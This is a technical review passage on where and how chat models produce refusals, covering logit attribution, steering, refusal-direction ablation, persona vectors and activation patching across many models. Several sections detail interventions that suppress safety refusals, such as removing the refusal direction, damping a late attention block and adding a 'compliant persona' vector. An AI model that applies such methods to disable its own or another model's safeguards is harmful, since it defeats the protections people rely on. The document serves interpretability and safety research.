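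The probing results for harmfulness looked quite different. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's internal vectors, here to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. Averaged over layers, probes on attention updates did better than probes on MLP updates in all 36 models, with the largest advantage in early layers. Post-training did not systematically improve the probes for either module. The base models could already distinguish the two kinds of prompt, but they did much less to raise the scores of refusal words. Attention seems to do more to produce the signal, while MLPs do more to turn it into words. This also fits the finding by Siu and colleagues that MLP contributions to the refusal direction itself were smaller than those of attention and more spread out over the layers.

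### How late the writing is

The final quarter of the network supplied a median of 23.01% of the positive MLP writing before post-training, about what an even spread across layers would give, and 63.86% afterwards. This agrees with the logit lens result from Howard and colleagues, in which "sorry" became the top-ranked word at block 22 or 23 of 28.

Training may not fully explain the shift. The researchers measured instruct models with their chat templates and base models at the end of the input, so the text differed as well as the weights. They therefore repeated the comparison on six pairs, giving both models in each pair the same plain text, which ended with a cue for the assistant's response.

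| Model pair | Net MLP writing, base | Net MLP writing, instruct | Final-quarter share, base | Final-quarter share, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.1 | 6.2 | 25% | 23% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.9 | 14.7 | 72% | 79% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.7 | 1.1 | 33% | 22% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 3.7 | 4.7 | 50% | 43% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 1.0 | 5.6 | 21% | 61% |
| Gemma-4-12B | −1.7 | 7.8 | 20% | 15% |

Net writing rose in all six pairs, but the share from the final quarter of layers rose in only two. Post-training clearly strengthened the writing. Its concentration in the last layers seems to depend partly on the chat template, which is present in normal use but was missing here.

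Refusal words may also get their scores raised late simply because transformers write most words late. In a 12-layer model trained on ordinary web text, Oskin looked for MLP neurons that contributed strongly to enough predictions to show which tokens they write. Only 1 or 2% of neurons qualified in the first layers, compared with half by layer 8 and 95% in the last layer. The control lists show that MLPs favour refusal words over arbitrary ones, but Weng and colleagues do not report whether another contrast between prompts, such as English against French, would raise the scores of its related words equally late.

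### Does the result depend on the word list?

Any short list of tokens is a rough proxy for refusal. Epifantsev and colleagues found that "I" opened most of Llama-3.1-8B's refusals of hazardous questions and almost none of its other replies. The others most often began with "The" (31.2%) and "To" (28.2%), and "The" is not on Weng and colleagues' compliance list. In *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026), "I can't" accounted for about 88% of refusals by Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, but the phrase's log-probability separated refused from answered prompts with an AUROC of only 0.764.

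Weng and colleagues tested three alternatives to their list on three instruct models. One follows Arditi and colleagues and has "I" as its only refusal token. For the other two, the team collected replies to a separate set of prompts and ranked the tokens in the first eight positions by how much more often they appeared in refusals than in compliant replies. One list keeps the three tokens most associated with refusal and the three most associated with compliance, and the other keeps eight of each.

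With the original list included, this gave 12 combinations of model and list. MLP net writing was higher in the instruct model than in its base model in all 12, and the last layer's MLP made the largest single contribution in 11. MLPs also outscored attention in 11. The exception was Qwen3-8B with the eight-token list, where attention scored 7.73 and MLPs 7.16. With the original list, attention in the same model scored −1.94, so the balance between modules can depend on the chosen words. The exception does little to weaken the main result, because the eight-token list looks like a poor one for the first word of a reply. Its compliance side includes "sentence", "five" and "three", which probably reflect what the calibration prompts asked for.

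### A writer and an opposer in Sarvam-30B

Kompella and Mahajan (2026), in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, studied a different kind of network, a mixture-of-experts model called Sarvam-30B. It is a reasoning model for English and the major Indian languages, with 19 layers numbered from 0 to 18. In every layer after the first, 128 smaller networks, called experts, replace the single MLP. A router picks six of them for each token, and a shared expert processes every token.

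The model refuses harmful requests more reliably in English than in other languages. The two researchers used matched harmful and harmless prompts in six languages to find where this difference arises. In the middle of the network, the direction that separates harmful from harmless prompts was almost the same across languages. But when the model refused, the accompanying change in the residual stream was nearly perpendicular to that direction at every layer, with cosines of at most 0.10. This change was by far largest at layer 18, which again suggests that late blocks add something new to the residual stream.

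Kompella and Mahajan first looked for these blocks by applying direct logit attribution to prompts that the model refused. Expert blocks in layers 14 to 16 raised the logit of the refusal token. The expert block in layer 17 lowered it by 3.0. In layer 18, the expert block raised it by 2.5 while attention lowered it by 2.0. It is hard to tell which of these contributions matter because positive and negative ones of similar size are so close together.

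They therefore relied more on a second method, gradient×activation. For a block with output $c$ it computes

$$g_c = c \cdot \frac{\partial z}{\partial c},$$

which estimates how much the logit $z$ would fall if the block's output shrank to zero, assuming that the logit keeps changing at its current rate. Unlike direct attribution, the gradient includes effects that pass through later blocks. The expert block in layer 18 now scored +9.5 and the attention block −8.9, with every other layer near zero. Kompella and Mahajan call the first a writer and the second an opposer.

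The two methods agree on the signs in layer 18, but the last expert block's score rises from +2.5 with direct attribution to +9.5 with the gradient. Indirect effects cannot explain this rise, because there is no later block for it to act through. If both methods measured the same logit, the cause must be the final normalization, which direct attribution holds fixed and a gradient normally does not. Multiplying the whole final state by a constant doesn't change the normalized state, so the gradient scores of its parts must add up to zero. If the last expert block scores +9.5, everything already in the stream must score −9.5 in total, whatever the model has learned. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) describes normalization as creating this kind of zero-sum relationship between components, and proposes treating the normalization scale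 as a constant when computing gradients.

So an opposing total about as large as the writer's contribution is not evidence of an opposer. The useful evidence is that nearly all of that total came from a single attention block, and changing the block is the best way to test this. Kompella and Mahajan scaled or edited several components and measured recovery, the share of harmful prompts the model had previously answered that it now clearly refused. They also measured perplexity on Wikipedia text, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting ordinary language.

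| Intervention | Recovery | Perplexity relative to the unmodified model |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 18 attention × 0.5 | 54% | 1.09 |
| Layer 18 attention × 0.25 | 37% | 1.92 |
| Layer 18 expert block × 2 | 50% (6 prompts, degraded text) | 2.16 |
| Layer 18 shared expert × 3 | 0% | 23.7 |
| Restricted edit to 8 attention heads | 3% | 1.01 |
| Removing 4 attention heads | 0% | 0.94 |

Halving the attention output recovered more than half of the missing refusals with little increase in perplexity, and the model refused only 1 of 35 harmless prompts. Amplifying the writer damaged the text long before it produced reliable refusals. Steering an earlier layer at every generated token also worked, but its effect on perplexity was not measured. The recovery figures come from different sets of prompts, so small differences between rows mean little.

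Halving this attention block's output recovered refusals, which supports the claim that the block suppresses refusal. But cutting the output to a quarter recovered fewer, which would be surprising if the block only suppressed refusal. Sarvam-30B also reasons before it answers, so reducing the output presumably affected the chain of thought as well as the first word of the answer.

Editing the heads with the highest scores left the rate unchanged at 3%. Most of those replies had not reached a clear answer within the length limit, so this test was weaker than the others. Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, had more success with heads in other reasoning models. They trained a probe to predict refusal, fed it each head's output separately, and found a small number of heads, mostly in deeper layers, that lowered its score. Setting 3% of heads to zero brought the rate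 of harmful replies below 10%. That would be about 30 of the 1,024 heads in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, far more than the four or eight edited in Sarvam-30B. The opposing effect may be spread over too many heads for editing a few to matter.

Some of these results held in Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that does not reason before answering. By direct attribution, attention played almost no role. With gradients, the expert block in layer 47 scored +10.2 and the attention block in layer 40 scored −10.2. The matching magnitudes are less striking than they look, for the reason given above. Damping the opposer left perplexity unchanged, but Kompella and Mahajan give no recovery rate for it. Amplifying the writer over a band of layers raised refusals by 24 percentage points, to 59%. Stronger amplification did not raise refusals further, and beyond a factor of three the model stopped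 producing usable text.

### Cancelling terms and missing paths

Large terms of opposite sign are normal in logit attribution. Oskin compared the contributions of single neurons and attention channels in 18 models and found that those pushing away from the predicted token added up to a median of seven times the net contribution towards it. Some of this comes from later blocks that erase what earlier ones wrote, as *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (2023) documents for an early attention head in a four-layer transformer. Attribution assigns the head a large contribution and the later components a large opposite one, although almost none of the head's output remains at the end. The −3.0 and +2.5 in Sarvam-30B's last two expert blocks could be a similar case.

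Oskin also looked for components that specifically suppress a particular word. Removing the eight strongest suppressors of a runner-up token made it the top prediction in only 8 to 26% of cases, no more than for any other token. So on ordinary text, a component with a negative score for a word is seldom dedicated to suppressing it. Refusal could be an exception, since developers train models to choose between two specific kinds of reply, but showing this would require an intervention like the one on Sarvam-30B's attention.

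Attribution can also exaggerate the importance of late layers, because their output reaches the unembedding nearly unchanged. In Oskin's main model, the later half of the network received about twice as much attribution as the earlier half. Yet removing the 16 strongest contributors from the later half changed 32% of predictions, while removing the 16 strongest from the earlier half changed 29%. This pattern did not hold in all of the other models. Removing strong contributors also lowered the predicted token's logit by only 42 to 50% of what their attributions implied, because the remaining components made up for the rest.

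The error in the three-dimensional example is the hardest to correct. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) divides the effects that direct attribution omits into those of normalization, later attention and later MLPs. A better linear readout could in principle correct for the first two. But if a head's output raises a word's score only after an MLP has transformed it, no linear readout of the earlier state will detect that head's contribution. This matters for attention's low scores in Weng and colleagues' models. When they replaced attention outputs with those from a matched prompt of the opposite kind, the final refusal score generally moved in the expected direction, although attention had contributed little to it directly.

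## How strongly, and at what depth, the direction controls the output

A more direct approach than attribution is to change the amount of the refusal direction in the residual stream, run the rest of the network, and look at the output. The result reflects the direction's effect on the words through every path, including those through later blocks.

### A gradual score and a sudden refusal

Tan set the refusal component at the last prompt position of Gemma 2B IT to fixed values between 0 and 12, just before layer 10, and let the remaining layers run normally. The refusal score rose smoothly and roughly in a straight line over the whole range, with no sign of saturation. Tan ran the test because saturation, where moderate changes to a strong signal have no effect, could have explained why replacing single blocks had barely moved the score.

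The text changed more suddenly. In the replies Tan sampled, clear refusals appeared at a component of about 6. Without intervention, the component is about 4 on his harmless prompts and about 11 on his harmful ones.

A smooth score can produce an abrupt change in text because tokens compete. Suppose that only "I" and "Sure" are in the running, that they tie when the component $c$ is 6, and that each further unit adds 1 to the lead of "I". Then

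$$P(\text{I}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(c-6)}},$$

which gives 12% at a component of 4, 50% at 6 and 99% at 11. A model that always writes its top-ranked token switches from "Sure" to "I" at exactly 6, although nothing special happens to the logits there. The rest of the reply then changes too, since every later token depends on the text so far. Tan's score doesn't show the crossing because it compares "I" with the average of all other logits, not with its strongest competitor. It was about 18 on the harmless prompts and 25 on the harmful ones.

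On these figures, a harmful prompt can lose almost half of its refusal component before the reply changes. Counting only refusals would therefore make a block that supplies 2 of the 11 units look irrelevant.

Tan also found that harmful and harmless prompts got different scores even at the same component value, so the component at that position and layer cannot be the only influence. He could not explain this, but his best guess was self-repair. His other measurements suggest a simpler possibility, that later blocks brought in more of the signal from elsewhere. He changed only the last position, at layer 10, while information about the harmful word was still moving to that position between layers 6 and 12. The gap in the component between the two kinds of prompt also kept growing until layer 12.

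Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, ran a similar test that closes this loophole. They set the component at every token position in a middle layer, on a scale where 0 is the average for harmless prompts and 1 the average for harmful ones. With $\nu$ for the harmless mean, $r$ for the harmful mean minus the harmless one, and $\mathrm{proj}_r$ for the part of a vector that lies along $r$, the new state is

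$$h' = h - \mathrm{proj}_r(h) + \mathrm{proj}_r(\nu) + \alpha r.$$

In Llama 3 8B, this brought the refusal curves for harmful and harmless prompts much closer together than simply adding the direction did. The curves still coincided only around $\alpha = -0.5$ and $\alpha = 1.5$, where the model presumably refuses most prompts or answers most prompts, whether or not they are harmful. Later blocks may rebuild part of the signal from other information, or they may respond to something else about the request, possibly the separate harmfulness direction. According to *Minionese*, Zhao and colleagues extracted that direction from the part of the prompt containing the user's instruction, and the refusal direction from the template markers that follow.

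The formula also corrects the reference point, because a component of 0 does not mean there is no refusal signal. Tan's harmless prompts had a value of 4, so setting the component to 0 moves the state outside the range of those prompts. Hermes Eagle RWKV v5, a recurrent model, produced nonsense when Marshall and colleagues removed the component entirely, and coherent text when they set it to the harmless average.

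Joad and colleagues added refusal directions to Gemma-2-9B at four strengths and classified the whole replies. The table shows the share of prompts the model refused, for a safety direction and for a direction computed from requests the model cannot fulfil.

| Strength | Safety direction, harmful prompts | Safety direction, benign prompts | Inability direction, harmful prompts | Inability direction, benign prompts |
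|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 95% | 25% | 89% | 22% |
| 30 | 97% | 59% | 91% | 38% |
| 60 | 100% | 99% | 95% | 69% |
| 100 | 100% | 100% | 99% | 96% |

Harmful prompts reach the ceiling first, as expected if they start closer to the threshold. The trend across the four steering strengths is more reliable than the comparison with the unsteered model. Joad and colleagues chose the prompts so that the unsteered model refused half of each group, yet with the weakest steering, the model refused less than half of the benign prompts.

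The effect reverses when steering is too strong. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), steering towards refusal raised the refusal rate on unsafe requests to a peak of 90 to 95% in Qwen3-4B and 40 to 77% in Qwen3-1.7B. At higher strengths, the rate fell to nearly zero, probably because the added vector disrupted the model's other computations. Tan's straight line therefore applies only to a limited range of steering strengths, and a model that stops refusing under strong steering may still have its refusal signal.

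### Restoring a single coordinate

Removing the refusal direction could stop refusals by damaging something else in the network. A stricter test damages the network first, then checks whether restoring only the refusal component repairs the output. In *From Trait Vectors to Circuits*, Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu (2026) ran this test on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using a direction from layer 15 of 28 and the log-odds score of Arditi and colleagues. On 64 harmful prompts, the unmodified model scored 4.943 on average, equivalent to a 99.3% probability of a refusal token.

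They treated the model as a graph in which each edge carries the output of one component to the input of a later one. Of about 261,000 edges before layer 15, they selected the 3,000 that seemed to contribute most to the refusal component at that layer. They then replaced the values on these edges with values from a run without the refusal direction. The score fell to −9.734, which corresponds to a probability of less than 0.01%. When they did the same to three random sets of edges, the score stayed between 4.55 and 4.70.

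Finally, they kept the damage but restored the normal refusal component at layer 15, which is one number per prompt token. The score rose to 4.099, or 98.4%. The share of the loss recovered was

$$\frac{4.099 - (-9.734)}{4.943 - (-9.734)} = 94.2\%.$$

Restoring the complete layer-15 state brought the score back to 4.943, as it should, because the later layers then receive their normal input.

The layers after 15 can produce an almost normal refusal score from this component, even when the rest of the state comes from a damaged network. Which edges they use is a separate question. But the damage was unusually easy to repair using this component, because the researchers had selected the edges for their contribution to it and the replacement values came from a run that lacked it. They caution that their result concerns one circuit and one score at the end of the prompt, and does not show that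 all natural refusal is one-dimensional.

Their experiment on sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, shows how much the result could depend on the way the state is damaged. They replaced parts of the state with values from a run with a different instruction, so everything the instruction affects could differ. Replacing the sycophancy component removed 30% of the model's shift towards sycophantic answers, replacing the rest of the state removed 49%, and replacing the whole state removed 81%. They did not run this version for refusal. Doing so would require states from matched harmless prompts, and would better test how much of an ordinary refusal depends on one coordinate.

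Other results suggest that a single coordinate is unlikely to be enough to capture refusal. When Joad and colleagues removed the safety direction, models still refused about 30 to 50% of the requests that were incomplete or beyond their abilities. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) reports that even five-dimensional subspaces failed to capture refusal in general contexts in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B. Yang and colleagues found that the written chain of thought in reasoning models partly counteracted steering when they held it fixed, but not when the model could rewrite it with the vector added.

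### The layers that respond to the signal

Arditi and colleagues removed the direction at every layer in their main experiment, which shows that some layer depends on it but not which one. Arditi later said that intervening in two or three middle layers can be just as effective, and took this as a sign that the model reads the direction in a local region.

Removing the direction in a narrow band of layers does not show which blocks read it. The direction stays missing from the residual stream until a later block writes it again, so the blocks that need it could come after the band. To address this, Arditi removed the direction in Qwen 1.8B from a chosen layer through to the end of the network, and varied the starting layer. Starting earlier than about layer 14 added little, so the earlier blocks apparently do not need to read the direction. Starting after about layer 17 had little effect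 on refusal, so most of the important reading had happened by then. Another experimenter, working with other Qwen models, saw only small effects from removing the direction at one to three layers, and had to remove it at seven or more to match removal everywhere. The reading may happen in a local region, but the width of that region seems to vary.

The choice of measure also matters, because interventions that look equivalent in the text can leave quite different amounts of the refusal signal in place. In Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu's model, removing the direction at layer 15 alone lowered the average score from 4.943 to −4.064, while removing it at all layers lowered it to −12.642. Both reduced scores correspond to a refusal probability below 2%, so a count of refusals would hardly distinguish them, but on the log-odds scale, removing it at layer 15 alone had only about half the full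 effect.

*Refusal Steering* (2025) measured how well the projection onto a refusal direction tracked refusal confidence in Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking. The correlation peaked at 0.835 at layer 42, deep in the network, which on its own would suggest that the model reads the direction later than the middle layers. The result is still compatible with reading in the middle layers, because late states also contain the results of that reading, including the words the model is about to write.

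### A persona vector that overrides refusal

Results in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (Zhong and Li, 2026) seem to favour late layers. Zhong and Li computed a "compliant persona" direction by comparing states under instructions to answer directly with states under instructions to be evasive. They added this direction at layer 20 of Llama-3.1-8B (32 layers) and Qwen2.5-7B (28 layers), then tried to restore refusal by either adding the refusal direction or removing the persona component. The table gives refusal rates on 313 harmful prompts.

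| Condition | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 97.4% | 69.0% |
| Persona added at layer 20 | 1.6% | 31.9% |
| Persona, plus refusal direction at layer 14 | 2.6% | 23.0% |
| Persona, plus refusal direction at layer 22 | 42.8% | 69.6% |
| Persona, plus refusal direction at layers 22 and 24 | 65.5% | 70.0% |
| Persona, then its component removed at layer 20 | 96.8% | 67.1% |
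| Persona, then its component removed at layer 22 | 85.9% | 75.7% |
| Persona, then its component removed at layer 24 | 49.8% | 38.3% |
| Persona, then a random direction removed at layer 22 | 1.6% | 32.3% |

Not all of the lost refusals became harmful answers. With the persona added, the classifiers labeled 56% of Llama's replies as neither refusals nor harmful. Zhong and Li describe such replies as typically incoherent or off-topic.

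They conclude that the model still computes refusal as usual, but that the persona prevents late layers from expressing it. The order of the interventions mostly reconciles this with Arditi's finding that the middle layers do the important reading. The persona enters at layer 20, after the middle layers have read the refusal signal and written their results. Adding more of the refusal direction at layer 14 strengthens a signal that is already strong on harmful prompts, and the persona can then override its effects. A refusal vector added at layer 22 arrives after the persona. The two findings can both be right if the middle layers read the signal in an ordinary run and later layers can still change the outcome.

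The late additions show that layers after 22 can respond to a refusal vector, but not that they depend on one in an ordinary run. Zhong and Li also computed refusal directions separately at different depths, so the late vector may already include some of what the middle layers write and be closer to refusal words.

The failure of the early addition is hard to interpret. In Llama, removing the persona component at layer 22 restored refusal to 85.9%, but only to 31.9% when the refusal direction was also added at layer 14. The early vector therefore did damage of its own, as Zhong and Li acknowledge. With the early vector and the persona together, one classifier rated 98% of Llama's replies unsafe, but a separate judge found almost no harmful information in them, so the replies may have been malformed.

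Removing the persona component at layer 20 undoes the addition immediately after it is made, so a return to normal is expected. The results at layers 22 and 24 are more informative. Removal at layer 22 still restored most of Llama's refusals, so much of the persona's effect must come from later blocks. Removal at layer 24 restored only about half, so some of the effect had already passed into other parts of the state.

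It is also unclear whether the persona works by cancelling the refusal direction. Zhong and Li rule this out because the cosine between the persona vector and the refusal direction is only −0.18 in Llama and −0.28 in Qwen. But the amount cancelled also depends on the persona vector's length. At a cosine of −0.18, a vector of length 20 lowers the refusal component by 3.6, which may or may not be enough to cross a threshold. Measuring the refusal component before and after adding the persona would answer the question.

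Multiple-choice questions suppress refusal differently: they keep the signal along the refusal direction weak, so the later layers have little to turn into refusal phrases. Epifantsev and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between the model's states and the refusal direction at layer 11 of Llama-3.1-8B. For hazardous questions that the model usually refused in open form, it was 0.11 to 0.12. For the same questions in multiple-choice form, it was under 0.04, close to the 0.03 for benign prompts. Disabling the ten attention heads that most favoured the answer letters raised the probability of a refusal token only from below 1% to about 5%.

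### When a removed signal comes back

Self-repair can keep a model refusing after a researcher removes a component that contributes to refusal, so continued refusal doesn't show that the component was unnecessary. Tan set the refusal component in Gemma 2B IT to zero at different layers and found that it tended to return, more strongly the earlier he removed it. After removal at layer 5, it returned to nearly its original level.

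Tan calls this regrowth self-repair, but some of it would happen even if the removal did not change the later blocks' output, because many of the blocks that normally write the signal come after layer 5. In the strict sense, self-repair means that these blocks write more of the signal than usual. Comparing each block's output with its output in an unmodified run would show how much of the regrowth is self-repair.

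Even a change in a later block's contribution need not be a response to damage. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, studied how four chat models judge statements true or false. They identified the one or two neurons that carried about half of this judgement in each model, varied the strength $\lambda$ of their signal, and measured the contribution $E_r$ of later units such as neurons. Between the normal signal ($\lambda = 1$) and its exact opposite ($\lambda = -1$), the contributions roughly followed a straight line:

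$$E_r(\lambda) = \mathrm{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda.$$

A unit with $\mathrm{own}_r = 1$ and $\gamma_r = -3$ normally contributes −2, so it works against the judgement. With the signal removed ($\lambda = 0$), it contributes +1 and looks like a backup that has just switched on, even though its relationship to the signal hasn't changed. Ahmad and colleagues found reliable slopes for 68 of 81 units, and 52 of the 68 were counterweights of this kind. Whether refusal works the same way is an open question, but their account gives another reason to vary the dose, since a single removal can't distinguish a unit that switches on from one whose contribution changes linearly with the signal.

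In *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2026) give the most direct evidence that refusal has hidden backups. They used sparse autoencoders, separately trained networks that break a residual state into many features, few of them active at once. They searched for sets of features whose removal changed a refusal into compliance. Of the features they selected, 77 of 110 in Llama-3.1-8B and 1,656 of 2,538 in Gemma-2-2B were inactive on the prompts where they had seemed critical. Yet when they removed only the active features, many refusals returned. Removing the active features probably switches on some of the inactive ones, which then support refusal.

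Prakash and colleagues observed this switching directly. When they removed the active features in Llama, 74% of the silent ones became active, about 97% of them at the marker that opens the text. The user's request comes after that marker, so the state there contains no information about it. These features therefore can't be a second detector of harmful requests, though they can still affect the reply. In Gemma, the activity was spread over more tokens, and forcing the features on made the model warn against or refuse harmless requests, such as a question about meditation. This is better evidence for a backup specific to refusal.

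If the model still refuses after one component is removed, this shows only that it can refuse without that component while all the others are available. The component may still have raised the score without being needed to cross the threshold, or other components may have compensated for its removal. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) proposes removing the main circuit first and then testing which of the remaining components have become important. The claim that a late block is unnecessary for refusal would be much stronger if it held up under that test, with the change in score reported alongside the number of refusals.

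## What happens when late attention or MLP outputs are swapped

Removing a signal can put the model in a state that no real prompt would produce. Activation patching reduces this problem by replacing a component's activation with the same component's activation from another prompt. If one prompt is harmful and the other is a harmless one with nearly the same wording, the swap mostly changes what the component has computed about harm.

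### Sufficient and necessary components

The researcher runs the model on a harmful prompt and a harmless one and saves the activations. They then rerun one of the prompts, replacing a chosen activation with its value from the other prompt's run and letting the rest of the network compute normally. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, stress that the kind of evidence depends on which run is patched. If an activation from the harmful run makes the model refuse the harmless prompt, it is sufficient for refusal. An activation in the harmful run is necessary if replacing it with its value from the harmless run stops the model from refusing.

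With $S_H$ and $S_B$ for the refusal scores of the normal harmful and harmless runs, and $S_{B \leftarrow H}$ and $S_{H \leftarrow B}$ for the scores after a swap into the harmless and harmful run, the effects are

$$\text{sufficiency} = \frac{S_{B \leftarrow H} - S_B}{S_H - S_B}, \qquad \text{necessity} = \frac{S_H - S_{H \leftarrow B}}{S_H - S_B}.$$

A value of 1 means that the swap moved the score all the way to that of the other prompt.

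Suppose the refusal component is 8 on a harmful prompt and 2 on a harmless one, and two blocks each supply 3 units of the difference. Swapping one block's output between the prompts gives a component of 5 in either direction. If the model refuses above 6, each block is necessary for refusal and neither is sufficient. If it refuses above 4, each is sufficient and neither is necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda describe these cases as AND and OR gates. The blocks contribute the same amount in both cases, so a score proportional to the component would give each block 0.5 in both directions, while a count of refusals would give 0 or 1 depending on the threshold and the direction of the swap.

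Swaps also miss contributions that are the same on both prompts. Swapping the output of a block that raises the logit of "I" by the same amount on both has no effect, however large that amount is. A late activation also reflects everything that earlier blocks computed about its prompt, so a late MLP output from the harmful run can be sufficient for refusal even if that MLP does nothing to detect harm.

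### Six heads in Llama-2

In *Refusal mechanisms: initial experiments with Llama-2-7b-chat*, Arditi and Obeso (2023) used this method before they began studying directions. They wrote 16 harmful and 16 harmless instructions of the form "Tell me how to make" followed by an object. Their refusal score was the logit of "Sorry" minus the logit of "Sure". They then copied residual states from runs on harmful instructions into runs on harmless ones, one layer and one position at a time.

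Two of the strong effects were expected. Swapping early states at the object's position effectively swaps the object. In late layers, the last position carries the whole output signal, so swapping its state replaces that signal, but the swap cannot show which blocks put the signal there.

The third effect was unexpected. It appeared in layers 5 to 15 at a bracket in the closing template marker, a token unrelated to the object. Inserting the layer-9 state there made the model refuse to explain how to make a pie, and the refusal was still about pie. *A replication of the initial experiments on the 'Refusal Mechanism'* found a similar signal in layers 8 to 15, at the token just after the object.

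Arditi and Obeso traced most of this effect to attention in layers 5 to 10, and then to six of the model's 1,024 heads. Inserting the six heads' outputs from harmful runs produced a half-hearted refusal, and doubling the outputs produced an explicit one. The heads were therefore sufficient to cause refusal, though the clearest evidence comes from outputs stronger than the model's own. Two attempts to stop refusals by suppressing the heads failed, so the heads were not necessary. This suggests that other routes can trigger refusal too. All six heads are too early in the network to turn the signal into words.

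### Late MLPs and late attention in Gemma 2B IT

Tan applied the method to the later layers. He first copied residual states from harmful into harmless runs, using his three pairs of prompts that differ by one token. Up to about layer 6 of 18, copying a state had an effect only at the differing word. After layer 12, it had an effect only at the last position, where it restored the full refusal score. In these prompts, the information that determines the first word has therefore reached the last position by layer 12, and late attention does not have to copy it from earlier positions again.

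Swapping single blocks barely changed the score, so Tan swapped them in groups. Each of the 12 groups covered either the attention or the MLP blocks in the early, middle or late third of the network, at either the differing word or the last position. He inserted each group's outputs from the harmless run into the harmful run. He called a group necessary if the swap closed at least half of the gap between the normal scores of about 25 and 18.

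The late MLPs at the last position passed this test, but late attention did not. In the middle third of the layers, both attention and MLPs at the last position were necessary, as expected if attention brings in the signal there.

Closing half the gap leaves a score of about 21.5, which might still produce a refusal. Tan saw clear refusals at a refusal component of about 6, which would correspond to a score of roughly 20 if the score rises linearly between the two prompts. So "necessary" here means the group supplies a large part of the score, and a group that fails the test could still supply 3 of the 7 points.

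Attribution had credited late attention with raising "I" a lot, but the two results are compatible if it does so by similar amounts on both prompts. For a block with output $c$ and Tan's readout direction $w$, and with the normalization scale held fixed,

$$\text{attribution} \propto w \cdot c^{H}, \qquad \text{direct effect of a swap} \propto w \cdot (c^{H} - c^{B}).$$

A block that adds 5 to the score on harmful prompts and 4.5 on harmless ones gets an attribution of 5, but swapping it changes the score directly by only 0.5.

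At least two other explanations are possible. In response to harm, late attention may raise "I" in some layers and lower it in others, so that the changes cancel when Tan swaps the whole group. Or the swap may remove a real contribution and the late MLPs may compensate for it, which is called self-repair. An experiment could test for self-repair by swapping late attention while holding the late MLP outputs at their values from the harmful run. A drop in the score would mean the MLPs had been compensating. The experiment would be a form of path patching, in which a change reaches only chosen later components. Tan did not resolve the conflict, so all three explanations are guesses.

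His results may not extend to other prompts either. He found eight middle-layer heads that attend from the last position to the differing word, and swapping only these heads moved the score 90% of the way to its value on the harmless prompt. On a larger and more varied set of prompts, the same swap still moved the score but did not lower the refusal rate.

### Late blocks under different kinds of training

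Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, swapped activations in three larger models, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B. They trained the base versions either on example replies, on example replies with written reasoning about safety, or with ORPO, which uses pairs of preferred and rejected replies. They then inserted activations from harmless prompts into runs on harmful prompts, using 256 prompt pairs.

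Swapping whole residual states had the largest effect in late layers in every case. This is almost inevitable because a late state at the last position determines the output. Swapping single blocks and heads within the five most influential layers is more informative. A positive value means the swap weakened refusal, so the component normally supports refusal.

In Qwen3-8B, MLPs had the largest effects under all three kinds of training. With ORPO, for example, the MLP in layer 32 scored +0.48, compared with +0.19 for the strongest head. But not every late MLP supported refusal. The one in layer 31 scored −0.36 after training with written reasoning.

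The results for Llama-3.1-8B depended much more on the training method. After training on plain example replies, the largest effect came from an attention head in layer 30, whose score of −0.33 means it suppressed refusal. After training with written reasoning, the MLP in the last layer scored +0.90, and the layer-30 head suppressed refusal less, at −0.20.

In Gemma-2-9B, all the components tested scored between +0.24 and +0.47 under two of the three methods. Five such scores add up to more than the whole gap between the prompts, so they cannot be separate shares of it. Each swap presumably also disrupts what other blocks contribute. The ranking of components under these two methods was unstable when Nguyen and colleagues resampled the prompts, as expected if many components matter about equally.

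These results suggest that late MLPs play a large role in some models, but that the relative roles of late attention and MLPs are probably not the same in every chat model.

### Swapping one layer at a time in 31 configurations

Weng and colleagues ran single-layer swaps on a larger scale, in 21 configurations without reasoning and 10 with it, counting a model tested in both modes as two configurations. They swapped the output of one attention or MLP block between matched prompts, in both directions, at the position that produces the first token of the answer. They recorded the change in the final refusal score and the change in what the same layer's MLP contributed to it.

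Replacing an MLP's output with its output from another prompt generally moved the final score towards that prompt's score, most clearly in later layers. The MLP's own contribution changed in the same direction, but this adds little evidence because that contribution is measured from the swapped output. Swapping attention outputs had a similar effect on the final score, mainly from the middle of the network onwards. The contribution of the MLP in the same layer changed only weakly and less consistently.

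If attention affects refusal through MLPs, it does not do so mainly through the MLP right after it. The effect could be spread over many later MLPs, or the attention output could directly make refusal words more likely. A single swap cannot distinguish these possibilities.

### Restoring MLP outputs after an attention swap

Weng and colleagues tested whether swapping attention outputs affects the refusal score through later MLPs. They swapped the attention outputs in a few layers near the middle of the network, then reset the MLP outputs in certain later layers to their values from the unmodified run. If the swap affects the score through those MLPs, resetting them should undo the effect.

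Let $S_{\text{clean}}$ be the normal score, $S_P$ the score after the attention swap, and $S_{P+D}$ the score when the MLPs are also restored. The total effect $T$, the blocked effect $B$ and the residual effect $R$ are

$$T = S_P - S_{\text{clean}}, \qquad B = S_P - S_{P+D}, \qquad R = S_{P+D} - S_{\text{clean}}, \qquad T = B + R.$$

If the attention swap raises the score on a harmless prompt from −6 to −1, and restoring the MLPs brings it back to −5, then $T$ is 5, $B$ is 4 and $R$ is 1. Restoring the MLPs blocks 80% of the effect. The remaining 20% reaches the score by other routes, such as later attention, MLPs outside the chosen layers, or the residual stream itself.

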